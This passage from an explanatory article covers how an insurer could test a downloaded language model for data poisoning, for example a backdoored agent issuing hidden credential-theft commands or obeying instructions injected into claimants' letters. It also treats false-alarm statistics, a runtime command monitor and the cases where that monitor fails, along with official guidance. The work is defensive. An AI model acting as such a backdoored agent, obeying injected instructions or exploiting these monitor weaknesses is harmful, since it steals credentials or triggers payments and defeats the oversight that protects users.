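For hidden commands, Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging an agent that issues one in response to more than 0.5 percent of 3,000 ordinary requests (more than 15) at high temperature. This threshold flagged all their poisoned agents and no clean control. But the insurer doesn't know which command to look for, so it would need a general detector, and that detector's false alarms alone could exceed 15. A person should therefore read every flagged command and raise the alarm only if at least one was uncalled for.

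### Testing the version that will run

The insurer runs the tests on the files it will install, in the same compressed form, and records their checksum. It also uses the same standing instructions, tools and document reader as the finished application, because any of these could change how the model treats a letter.

Before opening the files, the insurer scans them for ordinary malware. Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model. A malware scan finds such code but can't reveal behaviour the model learned in training.

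Suppose the reference obeys 212 of the 400 injections and the suspect obeys 258. The difference of 46 triggers the alarm, so the insurer writes 400 new documents and repeats the test. This time the suspect obeys 41 more injections than the reference, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The insurer can reject the model at this point without knowing whether the contractor acted deliberately. It might adopt the control model, which was trained without the suspicious data. But the control followed 53 percent of the injected instructions, so neither model should be able to request a payment after reading a stranger's letter unless a person approves it. A model can compare well with a reference model and still be unsafe, because the reference may be unsafe too.

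The insurer should repeat the tests whenever the model, its compression, instructions or tools change. If it fine-tunes the model on its own claims, it should test the result as a new model. It should also write new documents for each round and keep them private, so that no publisher can train a model to pass the tests.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. With a threshold of 8 points, a harmless model would set off the injection alarm by chance in about 1 test in 100, so twelve monthly tests would have about an 11 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the insurer acts only when a test on a second set of new documents confirms the alarm, the chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 0.1 percent a year.

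### Why most alarms may be wrong

Repeating the test with new documents guards against a misleading result caused by chance in the first set. It doesn't help if something harmless in the model triggers the test, and these false positives become a serious problem when poisoned models are rare.

Suppose 1 percent of models are poisoned, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of clean models. The table shows the results of scanning 10,000 models, first with this detector alone and then with a second, independent detector that has the same error rates.

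| | Poisoned models | Clean models | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged by one detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged by both detectors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

The first detector classifies about 95 percent of all models correctly, but about 85 percent of its alarms are false. Nobody knows how many published models are poisoned. If the true share is one in 1,000, fewer than 2 percent of the first detector's alarms are correct.

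The second detector clears most of the clean models that the first one flagged, but the two together miss 19 of the 100 poisoned models, while the first alone misses 10.

This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose both tend to flag models that are unusually likely to follow instructions, so half of the clean models that fail the first test also fail the second. Then both tests flag 248 clean models, and only 25 percent of the alarms are correct. Two sets of injections are likely to share this weakness. In the insurer's case, a better second test is to search the contractor's data for examples whose preferred response follows an instruction planted in a document, because a clean model's tendency to follow instructions would not put such examples into the data.

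How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. The insurer can choose another model. A website that hosts thousands of models would do harm if it publicly accused 495 honest publishers, so it should treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Watching what the model does

Some faults will get past every test, so the last layer of protection is a program that checks each command before the agent runs it. Pallakonda and colleagues built one for their SilentCall agents. It needs no access to the model's weights or training data.

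A small classifier with 66 million parameters first labels the command safe, warning or critical based on the command alone, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Critical commands go to a slower judge, a language model with 2 billion parameters, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

In a test on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were malicious, the classifier alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35 percent of the legitimate ones. Adding the judge lowered this false-positive rate to 1.73 percent without missing any malicious commands. The classifier sent 42.9 percent of commands to the judge, and the average delay per command was 520 milliseconds.

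That share would be lower in normal use, because almost a third of the test commands were malicious and all of those went to the judge. If nearly every command were legitimate, about 16 percent would go to the judge, and the average delay would be roughly 0.2 seconds.

The detection rate is much weaker evidence than it appears, because all 3,181 malicious commands were the same command placed in different conversations. The test shows that the monitor reliably detects this command, but not how many others it would detect. The classifier had not seen the command in training, but its training labels classed credential theft as critical.

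The monitor, like the model, needs to be tested in its final form, because small changes to the judge affected the results. A version with 0.8 billion parameters missed two malicious commands because the user was asking about credentials for the same storage service, which made the theft look like part of the task. In an earlier evaluation, when the judge was set to choose its words more randomly, detection fell to 73 percent and the false-positive rate rose to 29 percent.

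The published test also covered only shell commands, while the insurer's agent sends emails and requests payments. The insurer would have to repeat the measurements with its own tools and with injected instructions, which might fool the judge as well as the agent. If the 1.73 percent false-alarm rate held for an agent that issues 5,000 legitimate commands a day, someone would have to deal with about 86 false alarms daily.

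### Who can do which part?

The insurer could carry out only some of this work alone. The table shows what different organisations can usually do.

| Who | What they usually have | What they can do | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | The weights and the real application | Injection and context tests, high-temperature sampling, Microsoft's scanner, a runtime monitor | The training data and a clean control |
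| Model hub | The weights of many related models | Scan every upload, compare weights, measure the normal range for similar models | The true training recipe and the customer's application |
| Developer | The data, the recipe and earlier versions of the model | Screen examples, check labels, train controls, retrain without one source | Independence from its own commercial interests |
| Outside auditor | Whatever access the developer or customer grants | Any of these tests, given enough access and time | Proof that the data it receives are the data the developer used |

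A downloader can do much of the audit with modest equipment. 400 injections take about three minutes per model on a graphics processor at the speed Shao and colleagues report, so most of the work is writing the documents. Microsoft's scanner needs no extra training of the model, and its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model is well within the tested range.

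### What official guidance asks for

In its guide to attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) recommends that data publishers provide checksums for downloaders to verify. It says that filtering can remove some poisoned examples, but that finding them in a large dataset may be very difficult. It also says that detecting planted faults in finished models requires new approaches. The guide's section on poisoning attacks sets no sample size or acceptable error rate for a poisoning test.

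NIST also advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a system and to limit the damage its outputs can do. For the insurer, this means the program that reads claimants' letters should not be able to issue payments.

The European Union's guidance is more demanding but applies to few companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commits companies that sign it to checking training data "for indications of tampering". This is one of its measures against insiders who might sabotage training, and each company can choose how to do the check.

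The same code has sensible rules for evaluating a model's risks. Its signs of a sound evaluation include large enough samples, adequate statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions. Evaluators should have suitable access, which may include the model's internal activity and relevant training data. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

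A company can skip the independent evaluation if its model counts as at least as safe as an accepted reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The company must also foresee no materially different risks and know of no difference that would make the model more dangerous. A model poisoned by a contractor could meet all these conditions, because the poisoning might not change its scores and the company would not know about it. The company would still have to check the training data, so it might find the poison if it were careful.

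The insurer's model would almost certainly fall outside these rules. The chairs who led the drafting said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. EU law presumes that the rules cover a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold.

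The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning and prompt injection through documents among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but the code is voluntary. An insurer that wants a poisoning test with a stated sample size and alarm threshold will have to write those terms into its contract with the model's supplier.
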